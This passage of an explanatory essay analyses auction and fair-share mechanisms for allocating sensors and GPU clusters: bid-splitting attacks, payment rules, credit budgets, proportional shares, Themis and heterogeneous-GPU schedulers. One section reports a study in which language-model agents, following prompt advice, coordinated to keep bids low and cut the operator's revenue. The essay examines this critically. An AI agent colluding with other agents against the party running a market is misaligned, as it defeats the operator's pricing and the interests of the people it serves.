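Ng and colleagues proposed several ways to stop the sandwich attack, and the recorded bids make it possible to check them.

The most thorough fix is to replace the greedy algorithm with optimization software that looks for the set of bids with the highest total value. U1's three bids total 136 credits. If U2 couldn't start 4 hours later, accepting them would mean rejecting U2's bid of 1,590 credits, but would free the 97 sensors for the other 28 hours U2 wanted. U2 would therefore win unless other users had offered at least 1,454 credits for those hours, about 0.54 per node-hour. Splitting a request doesn't help under this rule, because three bids totaling 136 credits add the same value as one bid of 136.

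However, Ng warned that exact optimization could take more than an hour, too long for an auction that clears hourly. The plan was to run both methods and use whichever result was worth more. The greedy result would stand if the software didn't find a better one in time, which would probably happen most often when many bids were waiting. That is also when users had the most reason to attack. Exact optimization wouldn't stop underbidding either, because winners would still pay their bids.

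A simpler repair is to allow each user only one outstanding bid. U1 could then have entered the bid of 130 for 40 sensors but not the cheap fillers. This makes the attack pointless unless the user can bid under a second identity or ask a colleague to enter the fillers. The rule also prevents a user with two separate experiments from bidding for both at once. Ng and colleagues suggested a milder version that forbids only allocations that overlap in time.

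Neither version fixes the weakness in greedy clearing. A user who honestly needs 40 sensors and offers 130 credits would still displace U2, and the other 57 sensors would sit idle if everyone else wanted all 97.

The operator could also keep the greedy algorithm but consider a user's overlapping bids in reverse order, from the lowest value per node-hour to the highest. The algorithm would then reach U1's bid of 130 only after the bids of 1 and 5, both of which rank below U2's, so U2 would win all 97 sensors. Ng mentions a random order as an alternative, but with three bids, the high one would still come first a third of the time. The reverse order would also affect honest users. Someone with an urgent experiment and an unimportant one at the same time would have to withdraw the unimportant bid to avoid delaying the urgent one.

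Ng and colleagues proposed a fee for each revision to discourage underbidding, since it would give users a reason to start with a higher bid. But most Mirage users already revised too seldom, and a fee would make them revise even less. If they still started low because winners pay what they bid, the auction would clear at bids even further from their values.

In the thesis, the fee applies to new bids as well as revisions, so it would also make splitting more expensive. With a fee of f credits per bid, U1's three bids would have cost 136 + 3f, compared with 199 + f for a single winning bid. Splitting would stop being worthwhile once the fee reached about 32 credits. To deter the cheaper version, in which two bids total 4 credits, the fee would have to be about 195 credits, which would keep out most small experiments.

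### Payments that reward truthful bids

None of these repairs changes the payment rule. VCG payments would make a single auction strategyproof, but the operator would have to solve a separate NP-hard problem for each winner to calculate them.

If an auction allocates machines with the greedy algorithm and calculates VCG payments from the results, truthful bidding may not be a team's best strategy. In the example with 10 machines, F bids 60 for 6 machines and wins, and the two teams that want 5 machines each get nothing. Without F, those two teams would have got machines worth 48 + 47 = 95 to them, so the VCG formula charges F 95 credits for machines worth 60. F would do better to bid 50 and lose.

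Ng and colleagues thought that a payment rule from 2002 by Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham was a better starting point. It keeps the greedy algorithm. Each winner looks up the first bid that lost because of it, and pays that bid's value per node-hour for each node-hour it has won:

payment = (value per node-hour of the first bid displaced) × (node-hours won)

If a winner displaced nobody, it pays nothing.

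Suppose U1 values 97 sensors for 4 hours at 300 credits and enters that as a single bid. It wins and displaces U2, so it pays 0.512 credits for each of its 388 sensor-hours, or 199 credits in total. A lower winning bid wouldn't reduce the payment, and a bid below 199 would lose U1 the sensors it values at 300, so it has no reason to bid anything but 300.

The proof assumes that each bidder wants one particular set of machines at particular times and gets no value from anything else. Mirage's users were different, since most would accept many different sets of sensors and they could enter several bids. If U1 splits its request as it did in April 2005, the bid for 40 sensors displaces U2 and costs 0.512 × 160, or 82 credits. The two fillers are free because U2 has already lost and they displace nobody else. U1 pays 82 credits for all 97 sensors, less than half of what an honest bid would cost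 and less than the 136 it actually paid. Adopting this rule without limiting multiple bids would have made the sandwich attack more attractive.

Even if each auction is strategyproof, users can still gain by waiting for a cheaper one. Ng and two colleagues proposed a partial solution, Virtual Worlds, in 2003. The operator tracks what a winning team would have paid in each later auction before the team's deadline, and charges it the lowest of those prices. If a team wins at 8 credits but could have won two rounds later at 5, it pays 5 and has no reason to wait. The operator can't settle the bill until the team's deadline has passed.

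Ng later built on this idea in Roller, an auction for a rolling window like Mirage's. Users can't gain by misreporting their values or how many machines and hours they need. How well Roller protects against false reports about timing depends on its settings. Like the 2002 rule, it assumes that each user wants a single set of resources, so the proof doesn't cover a user who splits one job into three bids.

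### A planned market for bundles of GPU time

Auctionomics and OneChronos announced in July 2025 that they would build a financial market for GPU time using combinatorial auctions. Auctionomics designs auctions and was co-founded by the economist Paul Milgrom, who had explained with Ausubel why VCG auctions are so rare. OneChronos already runs combinatorial auctions for US stocks and says their daily volume is over $6.5 billion. Its chief executive, Kelly Littlepage, credits machine learning with making them fast enough.

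Participants would fix a price now for compute they receive later. The companies also want to let them eventually bid for compute together with electricity and energy storage. The market is meant for AI laboratories, universities, data centre operators and investors, whereas Mirage served a few research projects that paid in credits.

Littlepage told Axios that compute isn't really a commodity, because buyers can't store it or move it and one unit can't simply replace another (*The push to create a futures market for AI compute*, 2026). OneChronos addresses this with combinatorial bids. Salmon's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) explains that one buyer may need an unbroken stretch of time, while another would accept an interruption if someone else urgently needed the machines for a short time. A buyer may prefer Nvidia's B200 chips but be willing to use the older H100 for more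 hours at a slightly lower total price.

Few people could write out all such alternatives. Salmon reports that AI agents will take instructions in ordinary English and turn them into detailed, structured bids. A team might write that it has to finish a training run by Friday, prefers B200s and can tolerate one pause. An agent could turn this into two alternative bundles:

- 64 B200s for 40 hours, with at most one interruption, for up to $12,000
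- 64 H100s for 90 hours, with at most one interruption, for up to $11,000

These numbers are made up, but the agent does have to fill in how much longer the job takes on an H100 and what finishing by Friday is worth, because the team didn't say. If it gets either wrong, the auction will find the best allocation for bids that don't describe what the team wants. The team also has to trust whoever runs the agent with knowing the most it is willing to pay.

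The designers also had to decide what a unit of compute is. Buyers often think in terms of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes, while sellers offer clusters of chips for periods of time. In Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market*, Milgrom said they had settled on a building block, but he wouldn't explain it in detail. OneChronos declined to name any businesses that had signed up.

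The companies promised tools to detect manipulation, but their announcement didn't specify what winners would pay or whether one company could enter several bids. Splitting a request as U1 did won't help if the software finds the allocation with the highest total value, but if it relies on shortcuts to clear the auction quickly, bidders may find ways to exploit them.

In September 2025, the companies were hinting that the launch was imminent, according to Salmon. In August 2026, Axios reported that OneChronos was still waiting for federal regulators' approval and expected to start operating before the end of the year. DeFi Rate's *17 DCM Filings Signal Faster CFTC Approvals, Swelling Prediction Market Pipeline* lists OneChronos Markets among ten companies with pending applications to run an exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), though not specifically one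 for compute.

The CFTC has since asked for public comments on financial contracts tied to compute prices. According to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, one of the questions is whether compute is standardized enough to support a futures market. CME Group, a much larger exchange operator, had planned to launch simpler contracts on 5 October 2026, based on H100 and B200 rental prices, but has postponed them and is also waiting for approval.

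## Credits, budgets and proportional shares

Bidders in OneChronos's planned market will pay in money, which they could spend on something else, whereas Mirage's projects paid in credits that could buy only sensor time. *Mirage* (Chun, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) calls real money impractical in its setting. Ng adds that organisations often can't charge people for machines they already provide for free, and that charging may complicate their taxes. Credits avoid these problems, but they change how teams should bid.

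### What a credit is worth

The proof that truthful bidding is best in a second-price auction assumes that a winner gains its value minus its payment. This doesn't hold if a team's credits are about to expire, because the team gives up nothing by spending them. It then does best to bid its whole balance on any block it can use. Suppose A needs a block badly and has 10 credits left, while B and C have minor uses for it and hold 20 and 15. B wins because it has the most credits, and it pays C's bid of 15.

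A credit is worth something if the team can keep it for later. Let v be the days of work that a block saves the team, and λ the days that one more credit would save in a future auction. Winning at price p gains the team

v − λp

so the most it should pay is v/λ credits. Suppose a block would save either of two teams 6 days. The first is short of credits, and one more would save it half a day, so it bids 12. The second has plenty, and one more would save it only a quarter of a day, so it bids 24 and wins. Their needs are the same, and the operator decided the result when it handed out the credits.

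To work out λ, a team has to predict later prices, which depend on its rivals' bids. Suppose a team has 10 credits and will get no more. A block on Monday would save it 3 days and a block on Friday 5 days, and the highest rival bid on Monday is 5. If Friday's block will cost 6, the team can't afford both, so it should bid less than 5 on Monday and save its credits for Friday. If Friday's block will cost 11, the team can't afford it at all, so it should bid more than 5 on Monday. No Monday bid is best in both cases, so two second-price auctions in a row aren't strategyproof for a team with a fixed budget.

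### Hoarding, spending sprees and the operator's levers

AuYoung and colleagues argue that a virtual currency has to be "real enough" for users to want to save it. If users can easily get large amounts, they will bid as high as they can every time, and the community will again have to settle disputes by social convention.

But saving can also let one team outbid all the others combined. Suppose ten teams each get 100 credits a week and nine of them spend everything. If the tenth saves for nine weeks, it has 1,000 credits in the tenth week, while the others have 900 between them. That is arguably fair, since it went without compute for nine weeks, but the others may have a deadline in the tenth week too.

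An expiry date prevents teams from hoarding credits but makes them rush to spend what they have left before the deadline. On the last day, a team with 60 credits left may bid them all on rerunning an old experiment and outbid a team that has an urgent job but only 20 credits. The operator can reduce this rush by letting credits expire gradually.

Ng sorts the operator's levers into the number of credits in circulation, the time between payouts, and the rule for dividing each payout. The thesis simulates four such rules. The bank can

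- pay every team the same amount;
- pay more to teams whose bids vary less;
- pay more to teams that have submitted more bids;
- pay up to twice as much to teams whose recent jobs had short deadlines.

In one simulation with equal payouts, agents chose between a greedy strategy, which always spent heavily, and a more cautious one. Greedy agents ran down their balances and had to bid less and less, but in equilibrium each agent was still greedy with a probability of 40%. Across the simulations, strategies that considered the value of jobs tended to beat the others, and Ng found that paying more to active bidders effectively directed machines to the jobs with the highest values.

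Ng's simulated agents only choose how much to bid for jobs they have. Real teams could also exploit the rules for distributing credits. The rule that rewards activity counts losing bids, so a team could raise its income by bidding 1 credit for jobs that don't exist. Under the deadline rule, a team could claim that every job is due tomorrow. A rule that rewards steady bids gives teams a reason to bid the same amount for every job, which hides the information the auction is supposed to collect.

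### Mirage's bank

Each project in Mirage had an account that opened at a baseline balance. The baseline was 1,000 credits for most projects and 2,000 for two projects from the Intel laboratory itself. The operator could favour some kinds of use over others, such as research over coursework, by setting different baselines.

The projects also held shares, usually 1,000 each and 2,000 for the two local ones. After each auction, the bank paid the winners' credits back to all accounts in proportion to their shares. Chun and colleagues wanted to reward projects that stayed away when the sensors were in demand. If the other sixteen projects each held 1,000 shares, there were 20,000 in total. Suppose the winners pay 4,000 credits in the days before a deadline. A project with 1,000 shares then gets 200 credits back. If it started with 1,000 credits and spent nothing, it now has 1,200, while a project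 that spent all 1,000 has 200. In quiet weeks, winners pay little and there is little to share out, so using idle sensors hardly hurts a project's future chances.

Winners also got back part of their own payments. With 20,000 shares in total, a winning bid of 100 credits cost an ordinary project a net 95 and a local one 90. The discount is small with eighteen projects, but it could be large in a company where one team holds most of the shares. In Chun and colleagues' example of the policy, Alice has 80% of the shares, so she gets back 80 of every 100 credits she pays.

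The third part of the policy was a tax on savings. Every four hours, the bank took 5% of any savings above the baseline and redistributed it by the same shares. A project with 1,000 credits above the baseline would have about 735 of them left after a day and 116 after a week, not counting its small share of the redistributed tax. The designers chose these numbers so that an empty account would recover half its balance within a few days and all of it in about a week.

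Mirage's designers expected a few users to account for most of the usage and many to be idle for long periods, as on PlanetLab. Without a tax, the idle accounts would keep collecting a share of the payments from every auction, and heavy users would end up with hardly any credits even when nobody else wanted the sensors. Mirage's records show that usage was concentrated, with the four busiest projects using over 75% of the node-hours and one using 36% by itself. On the same assumption about shares, the seven inactive projects held 35% of the total, so more than a third of all payments went to accounts that never used the sensors.

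The tax also made it nearly impossible to save for a deadline. Researchers know the date of a conference months ahead, but by late March the tax would have taken almost all the credits a project gained by holding back throughout February. A slower tax would have let projects save for longer, but it would also have left more credits in idle accounts.

Chun and colleagues believed the policy would work but wrote that it still needed longer testing. Two years later, AuYoung, Chun and colleagues (2007) claimed in *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* that a well-chosen savings tax reduces the budget differences caused by such lopsided use. This is plausible because it follows almost directly from the arithmetic. But nobody ran Mirage without the tax to find out whether the tax led to sensors going to more valuable experiments.

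### A fixed price for people who can't wait

Some of Mirage's users asked for "buy-it-now" prices so they could get sensors without waiting for the auction. About 10% of the bids from January 20 to March 22, 2005 were for jobs that couldn't wait the hour until the next clearing. The 2007 paper reports that some users were unwilling or unable to accept the uncertainty of an auction, and proposes letting them buy immediately at a premium. But in 2008 AuYoung and colleagues listed buy-it-now pricing as future research, so it isn't clear that Mirage's users ever had it.

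The premium would have been hard to set. A fixed price that seemed high in a quiet week would have been too low just before a conference deadline. The first project to log in could then have bought every sensor, as in a first-come, first-served queue.

Bellagio, the same group's auction on PlanetLab, had the opposite problem. It received 23 bids in its lifetime, because few people wanted what its credits could buy. Every PlanetLab user already had an equal share of each machine for free, and Bellagio sold only increases to that share. With n users active on a machine, a user could buy an increase from 1/n of its processor time to at most 3/(n + 2), or from 10% to 25% with ten users. Many experiments were short of memory or disk bandwidth rather than processor time.

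Its credits were also meant to encourage research sites to contribute machines. Each site started with 100 credits per machine it had contributed, or between 100 and 2,200 in total, and at first its share of the proceeds also depended on how many machines it had contributed. Users turned out to want some machines much more than others, so the designers began giving the proceeds to the owners of the machines that the winners used.

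### Proportional shares

The proportional-share rule also spares bidders the wait. If team i bids xᵢ, its share of the machine is

share of i = xᵢ ÷ Σⱼ xⱼ

where the sum runs over all bids, and each team pays what it bid. Economists and engineers also call this the Kelly mechanism, after Frank Kelly's 1997 work on dividing network capacity. HP's Tycoon works this way too.

Suppose two teams would get values v₁ and v₂ from the whole machine and a proportional part of that from any share, and they pay in money or in credits that are just as useful elsewhere. Team 1 then gains

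v₁ × x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁

Its best bid is where the derivative with respect to x₁ is zero, and the same goes for team 2:

v₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1 and v₂x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1

Both left-hand sides equal 1, so v₁x₂ = v₂x₁. The bids are therefore in the same ratio as the values, and the shares are

v₁/(v₁ + v₂) and v₂/(v₁ + v₂)

If the values are 2 and 1, the teams bid 4/9 and 2/9, so they get two thirds and one third of the machine. The total value is 2 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 5/3. Giving the whole machine to the first team would yield 2, so the rule achieves 83% of the maximum value.

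The first team doesn't buy the rest, because a higher bid would also raise the price of the share it already has, much as in a uniform-price auction. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) note in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* that the rule would be efficient if every team ignored its own effect on the price.

Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that teams that do take this effect into account still achieve at least three quarters of the greatest possible total value. The theorem has three main conditions:

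- A larger share is always worth more to a team, but each further slice is worth no more than the one before, and a share of zero has no negative value.
- Each team maximises its value minus its payment.
- The bids form a Nash equilibrium.

It is possible to get as close to three quarters as you like. Suppose one team values the machine at 1 and a large number of others value it at v. With total bids of P, a team with value w and share s has its best bid where w(1 − s) = P. The first team's share is therefore 1 − P. Each of the others has a tiny share, so P is almost equal to v. The total value is then about

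(1 − v) × 1 + v × v = 1 − v + v²

which is lowest at v = 1/2, where it equals 3/4.

The first condition excludes all-or-nothing jobs. If two teams each need all 64 machines and bid the same amount, each gets 32, so the total value is zero. The second condition excludes credits that are worthless outside the auction. With a single machine and expiring credits, each team bids everything it has, so its share depends only on its budget.

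### Fixed budgets and many machines

*A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters* (Feldman, Lai and Zhang) studies what happens when teams have fixed budgets and several machines to bid on. Each team must spend its whole budget but chooses how to divide it, so it can bid more for the machines it wants most.

Suppose two teams with 1 credit each bid on two machines. Team 1 values machine 1 at 0.9 and machine 2 at 0.1, and team 2 has the opposite preferences. In one equilibrium, each team bids 0.9 credits on its favourite machine and 0.1 on the other. Each gets 90% of its favourite and 10% of the other, for a total value of 1.64 out of a possible 1.8. Splitting both machines equally would yield a total of 1.

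The same game has two worse equilibria, which are mirror images of each other. In one of them, the teams bid as follows.

| | Bid on machine 1 | Bid on machine 2 | Share of machine 1 | Share of machine 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 65% | 2% | 0.58 |
| Team 2 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 35% | 98% | 0.92 |

Team 1 concentrates its bids on machine 1 to protect its share, so team 2 gets nearly all of machine 2 for less than half its budget. Team 2 spends the rest on machine 1, which it hardly wants, because the credits have no other use. The total value falls to 1.50, or 83% of the best possible. Feldman and colleagues prove that two teams with equal budgets always achieve at least 75% of the best total if both place the same value on the whole cluster.

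An equilibrium doesn't always exist. If only one team wants a machine, any positive bid gets the team all of it, so the team can always do better by lowering its bid and spending the difference on other machines. Feldman and colleagues therefore require at least two teams to want each machine. An operator could get the same effect by placing a tiny bid of its own on every machine.

With many teams, the loss can be much larger. Suppose 110 teams with 1 credit each compete for ten machines. Ten teams are specialists that each want a different machine and value it at 1. The other hundred value every machine at 0.1 and spread their credits evenly. Each machine then attracts 10 credits from the generalists and 1 from its specialist, so the specialist gets one eleventh of it. The total value is 1.8 out of a possible 10. In general, the guaranteed efficiency with m teams shrinks in proportion to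 1/√m.

This loss comes from the worthless credits. If the same teams paid with money they would rather keep, the generalists would bid very little, each specialist would get about 90% of its machine, and the total would be about 9.1.

Fixed budgets protect small users. When m teams have equal budgets, each can get at least 1/m of the value it would get from the whole cluster by splitting its credits among the machines in the same proportions as everyone else's combined bids. No team values another's allocation at more than about 1.21 times its own.

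Feldman and colleagues then simulated 100 machines with 5 to 250 users. To find its best response, a user with budget X looks up the others' total bid yⱼ on each machine and the machine's worth wⱼ to itself. It then bids

xⱼ = (X + Σₖ yₖ) × √(wⱼyⱼ) ÷ Σₖ √(wₖyₖ) − yⱼ

and leaves out the machines with the lowest wⱼ/yⱼ, for which the formula would give a negative bid. The sums cover only the machines that remain.

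When every user kept updating its bids this way, the market settled within five rounds. Efficiency was about 90% regardless of the number of users. This was about 50% higher than when users bid in proportion to their preferences, or 30% higher if many of them wanted the same machines. The least satisfied user got more than 60% as much value as the most satisfied one, and almost no users would have preferred someone else's allocation. The most efficient allocation, by contrast, often gave some users nothing.

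These results are much better than the worst case, but they assume that users can calculate their best response. Feldman and colleagues also tried a simpler method where users repeatedly moved a little money from their least useful machine to their most useful one. With fewer than 60 users, the bids hadn't settled after 500 rounds, although the total value stopped changing much within 100. The simulated users' preferences were also random, whereas teams facing a deadline may all want the same machines.

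### Language-model agents and the proportional-share rule

Yao and colleagues had agents based on Google's Gemini Pro model bid for a single resource under this rule. In their main test, two agents played 10 rounds in separate sessions, without communicating. An agent's payoff was its value for its share minus its bid, so whatever it didn't spend was worth keeping.

The agents' play depended on the prompt. When told to maximise their payoff in the current round only, they played selfishly and converged to the Nash equilibrium. When told to seek the highest total over several rounds, they recognised that the game was repeated but changed their bids slowly, and the outcome depended on their first bids. When the prompt gave no horizon, their play was unstable.

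The agents learned from a third prompt that if they all cut their bids by the same factor, their shares would stay the same and their costs would fall. The prompt also included advice to bid well below the equilibrium as a signal, match a rival that also bid low, and punish one that took advantage. With this prompt, the agents restrained their bids together and, over three successive runs, ended up close to their highest possible combined payoff.

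In the run that Yao and colleagues quote, both agents apparently value the resource at 2, which would make the equilibrium bid 0.5 and each agent's payoff 0.50 per round. Agent 1 cut its bid to 0.1 and its rival cut to 0.2, so Agent 1 earned 0.57 with a third of the resource. Its best response to a bid of 0.2 would have been about 0.43, for a payoff of 0.94. But it stayed at 0.1, reasoning that the rival would probably drop to 0.1 too and that both would then earn 0.90.

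Yao and colleagues conclude that language-model agents tend to cooperate when they know that a game has several rounds and isn't zero-sum. Under this rule, the evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because the prompt had already explained the strategy. The agents could follow that advice even when ignoring it was profitable, but they didn't reliably discover the strategy when the prompt only mentioned future rounds.

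The paper also calls the result the best for social welfare, but its measure of welfare counts only the bidders' payoffs. Two equal agents split the resource in half whether both bid high or both bid low, and its total value is 2 in either case. If both bid 0.1, the operator collects 0.2 instead of 1.0, and the agents keep the difference. In a closed credit system, this would gain them nothing, because if every team halves its bids, they all have more credits to bid against one another for the same machines next week.

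Groups of more than two agents cooperated by restraining their bids when they could observe each other's bids. When they saw only the sum, they did not cooperate and behaved somewhat erratically. An agent needs only the sum to calculate its best response, and users see only the sum in the market that Feldman and colleagues describe. Publishing only totals might therefore make it harder for such agents to hold down prices together, but it could also make their bids less predictable.

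## Auctions in which teams report need instead of paying

An operator that doesn't want to manage a currency can run an auction without payments. The scheduler that assigns jobs to machines offers the idle GPUs to several jobs at once. A small program attached to each job answers with a table of how much each possible allocation would help the job. The scheduler compares the tables to decide how to allocate the GPUs.

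When teams report need instead of paying, they have a strong incentive to overstate it. *Themis* (Mahajan, Balasubramanian et al., 2020) quotes operators of GPU clusters at Microsoft, who find that users request more than they need and that staff have to take back the unused capacity. Staff at one cluster had asked users to "play nice", but some users always took over the capacity anyway. The paper's scheduler, also called Themis, is meant to remove the benefit of exaggerating by withholding part of what each winner would otherwise get.

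### What a job reports

Themis compares a job's finish time on the shared cluster with its finish time on a fair private share:

ρ = T(shared) ÷ T(private)

Mahajan and colleagues define finish-time fairness as the ratio ρ = T(shared) / T(private). T(shared) is the time from the job's submission to its end, including any waiting. T(private) is the time the job would take alone on 1/N of the cluster, where N is the average number of jobs competing for it. If ρ is 1 or less, the team loses nothing by sharing.

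The ratio depends on where the GPUs are as well as how many there are. In their measurements, the image-recognition model VGG16 trained on 103.6 images per second with four GPUs in one server, and on 80.4 with the four split across two servers. Inception-v3 trained on about 242 images per second either way. A scheduler that only counts GPUs could give the single server to Inception-v3, which doesn't need it.

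Each auction has four steps:

1. When the leases on some GPUs run out, the scheduler asks every job for its current ratio.
2. It offers all the free GPUs to the jobs with the highest ratios.
3. Each of these jobs reports the ratio it would reach with each possible set of GPUs.
4. The scheduler picks an allocation and leases the GPUs out again, for ten minutes at a time in the main tests.

*THEMIS*, an earlier version of the paper (Mahajan, Singhvi and colleagues, 2019), works through a bid from one of four jobs that share 16 GPUs. The job needs 10,000 GPU-seconds of work, so it would take 2,500 seconds on a private share of four GPUs. If it has just started and placement doesn't matter, it reports these ratios.

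| GPUs received | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish-time ratio | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.34 |

The last eight GPUs help less because none of the training runs in the job can use more than eight.

### Withholding as a hidden payment

Themis counts the value of an allocation as 1/ρ, so an allocation that lets a job finish in half the time has twice the value. The scheduler first looks for the allocation that maximises the product of all bidders' values. Economists call this allocation proportionally fair, which means that if the scheduler switched to any other, the bidders' percentage gains and losses in value would add up to zero or less.

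A team can't influence the product rule by multiplying all its numbers by ten, since that multiplies the product for every allocation by ten, but it can gain by lying about which machines it prefers. Suppose team J's job runs equally well on machines X and Y, while team K's job runs only on X. If both are truthful, the product is greatest when J gets Y and K gets X. If J instead claims that X is worth three times as much to it as Y, the scheduler gives it all of Y and a third of X, which raises J's true value from 1 to 4/3.

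Themis prevents this with the partial-allocation mechanism, which comes from Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*. Each team keeps only a fraction of its proportionally fair allocation:

fraction team i keeps = (product of the others' values with i present) ÷ (product of the others' values if i were absent)

If J is truthful, K is allocated all of X whether or not J takes part, so J keeps its whole allocation. K keeps only half of X, because its presence cuts J's value from 2 to 1. If J lies, K's value falls to two thirds of what it would be without J, so J keeps only two thirds of an allocation worth 4/3 to it. That gives J a value of 8/9, less than the 1 it gets by being truthful.

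The general proof resembles the one for VCG payments, with multiplication in place of addition. Team i ends up with

vᵢ × (product of the others' values with i present) ÷ (product of the others' values if i were absent)

As with VCG, i's report doesn't affect the divisor, and a truthful report makes the scheduler maximise the rest.

In the smallest case, two jobs compete for one divisible resource, and each job's value is proportional to its share. With shares s and 1 − s, the product s(1 − s) is greatest when s is one half. Either job would get the whole resource if the other were absent, so each halves the other's value. The payment factor is therefore one half, so each job gets a quarter of the resource and half is left over.

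With n such jobs, each keeps ((n − 1)/n)ⁿ⁻¹ of its share, which is 44% with three jobs and 39% with ten. Cole and colleagues prove that the fraction never falls below 1/e, or about 37%, however many bidders there are and whatever they want. They also prove that no strategyproof rule without payments can guarantee every bidder more than half of its proportionally fair value.

Withholding helps only when jobs want different machines and the operator doesn't know which machines each job wants. In the smallest case it doesn't help, because the operator could ignore the reports and give each job half.

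Cole and colleagues propose a second mechanism that wastes much less when many bidders want every item. It guarantees each bidder at least p/⌈p⌉ of its fair value, where p is an item's price in a market in which each bidder has one unit of play money, and ⌈p⌉ is that price rounded up. The item with the lowest fraction sets the guarantee. If that item's price is 10.5, the guarantee is 95%. But the mechanism only works if a set of items is worth the sum of what each item is worth alone, which excludes jobs that need their GPUs close together.

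### What the theorem covers

Mahajan and colleagues state that a single Themis auction is strategyproof, Pareto-efficient (no job could do better without another doing worse) and envy-free, but doesn't guarantee each job a ratio of 1 or less. In the smallest case, for example, two jobs each get a quarter of the resource, when each one's private share would have been half.

It also shows that the auction is Pareto-efficient only before the scheduler withholds anything, because withholding leaves half of the resource idle when either job could use it.

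The other two properties rest on proofs by Cole and colleagues, whose conditions GPU jobs don't fully meet. Their proof of strategyproofness for this formula assumes that half of an allocation is worth half as much. This doesn't hold in Themis because the time a job has already spent counts towards its ratio. A job submitted ten hours ago that needs another ten hours on four GPUs would finish 20 hours after submission, or 15 hours after with eight GPUs, so doubling its GPUs raises its value by only a third. Cole and colleagues prove envy-freeness only for bidders who add up the values of separate items and for those who need items in fixed proportions. Jobs that slow down when their GPUs are in different servers do neither. The proofs also assume that items can be divided at will, whereas Themis leases whole GPUs.

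### Repeated rounds and leftover GPUs

Themis reduces the problem of high ratios by running a new auction whenever leases expire. A job's ratio rises while it waits, which makes it more likely to be offered GPUs in the next auction and to win them. In the main tests, only the worst-off 20% of jobs could bid in each round. Themis gives the withheld GPUs at random to jobs that weren't invited to bid, so the GPUs don't sit idle.

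The 2020 paper claims only that this keeps the highest ratio as low as possible, although most jobs in the tests reached a ratio of 1 or less. To promise everyone a ratio of 1 or less, the operator would also have to turn some jobs away when demand is high.

The scheduler can hand out more GPUs at random than through the auction. Suppose 50 jobs can all use any GPU equally well and the scheduler invites ten to bid. The ten bidders keep 39% of the GPUs, or 3.9% each, and the other 61% goes to the 40 jobs that didn't bid, an average of 1.5% each. If the scheduler invited 25 jobs instead, bidders would keep 1.5% each and the rest would average 2.5%. Teams would then want to avoid looking needy enough to be invited. The auction withholds fewer GPUs when jobs want different ones, but the operator still has to keep the number of bidders small.

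### Tests from 2019

Mahajan and colleagues ran Themis on 64 GPUs in 20 rented machines and simulated a cluster of 256 GPUs. They based the workloads on Microsoft's records and compared Themis with their own versions of four other schedulers.

| Scheduler | Who gets free GPUs first | Highest ratio, as a multiple of Themis's |
|---|---|---|
| Gandiva | jobs with the strongest placement preferences | 2.2 |
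| Tiresias | jobs that have had the least GPU time | 2.25 |
| Optimus | jobs with the least time remaining | 1.75 |
| SLAQ | jobs whose models would improve most | 3.25 |

Themis did best on this measure, which is unsurprising because none of the other schedulers was designed to minimise it. Total GPU time is a more neutral test. When nearly all jobs were small, the schedulers needed about the same amount. With larger jobs, Themis was about 5% more efficient than Gandiva, its closest competitor, and about 250% more efficient than SLAQ.

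Themis also favours short jobs. In one pair of jobs from the test, the 83-minute job had a ratio of about 1.2 under Themis and 1.9 under Tiresias. The 580-minute job did slightly better under Tiresias, with a ratio of 0.9 instead of 1. An hour's delay barely changes a long job's ratio, so Themis makes long jobs wait.

Mahajan and colleagues simulated one dishonest job among seven honest ones, all otherwise identical. Only one machine in the cluster had eight GPUs, and all the jobs competed for it. The dishonest job exaggerated how much scattered GPUs would slow it down, or how well it would run on the big machine. Small exaggerations gained it nothing. Above 34%, its hidden payment jumped and it lost many of its GPUs. This supports the theory for lies about placement, but the simulation didn't test lies about how much work a job had left.

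### Fast and slow GPUs

Themis was designed for clusters with one type of GPU. Two schedulers from 2020, Gavel and Gandiva-fair, handle clusters that mix fast and slow GPUs, but *Optimal Resource Efficiency with Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Mo, Xu and Lau, 2024) shows that users can game both. In its example, three users share a slow and a fast GPU, and the fast one speeds up their jobs by factors of 2, 3 and 4. The user whose true factor is 2 can train about 3% faster under Gandiva-fair by claiming 2.8, and about 6% faster under Gavel by claiming 2.5.

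Mo and colleagues prove that no rule can be both strategyproof and envy-free if it also achieves the highest total training speed that envy-freeness allows. The same conflict arises if the rule guarantees each user at least what it would get from an equal share of every GPU type. They measure each job's speed relative to its speed on the slowest GPU.

Their two-user example has one slow GPU and one fast one. The fast GPU doubles user 1's speed and quadruples user 2's. To maximise total speed, the operator would give user 2 the whole fast GPU, for a total of 1 + 4 = 5, but user 1 would envy it. User 1 therefore needs the slow GPU plus a share x of the fast one, large enough that

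1 + 2x = 2(1 − x)

which gives x = 1/4. User 1 gets a speed of 1.5 and user 2 gets 3.

Now suppose user 1 claims that the fast GPU triples its speed. The condition becomes 1 + 3x = 3(1 − x), so x rises to 1/3 and user 1's true speed rises to 1.67. The operator gives user 1 just enough to prevent envy, so user 1 gets more by overstating how much the fast GPU speeds up its work.

An operator has to give up one of the three goals. Mo and colleagues' scheduler, OEF, has two modes. One keeps the envy-free allocation and assumes that users are honest. The other is meant for users who may cheat, and gives everyone the same speed. In the example, this second mode gives user 1 the slow GPU and half of the fast one, and gives user 2 the other half. User 2 has reason to envy user 1, who gets the same share of the fast GPU and also the slow one. The partial-allocation mechanism gives up efficiency instead.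 The table compares the users' true speeds under these rules.

| Rule | User 1 | User 2 | Total | User 1, if it claims a factor of 3 | User 2, if it claims a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total without envy | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.67 | 3 |
| Equal speed | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.86 | 2.4 |
| Partial allocation | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.89 | 1.5 |

Partial allocation is the only rule here under which a team gains nothing from either lie, but it reduces total speed by almost half unless someone else can use the compute it withholds.

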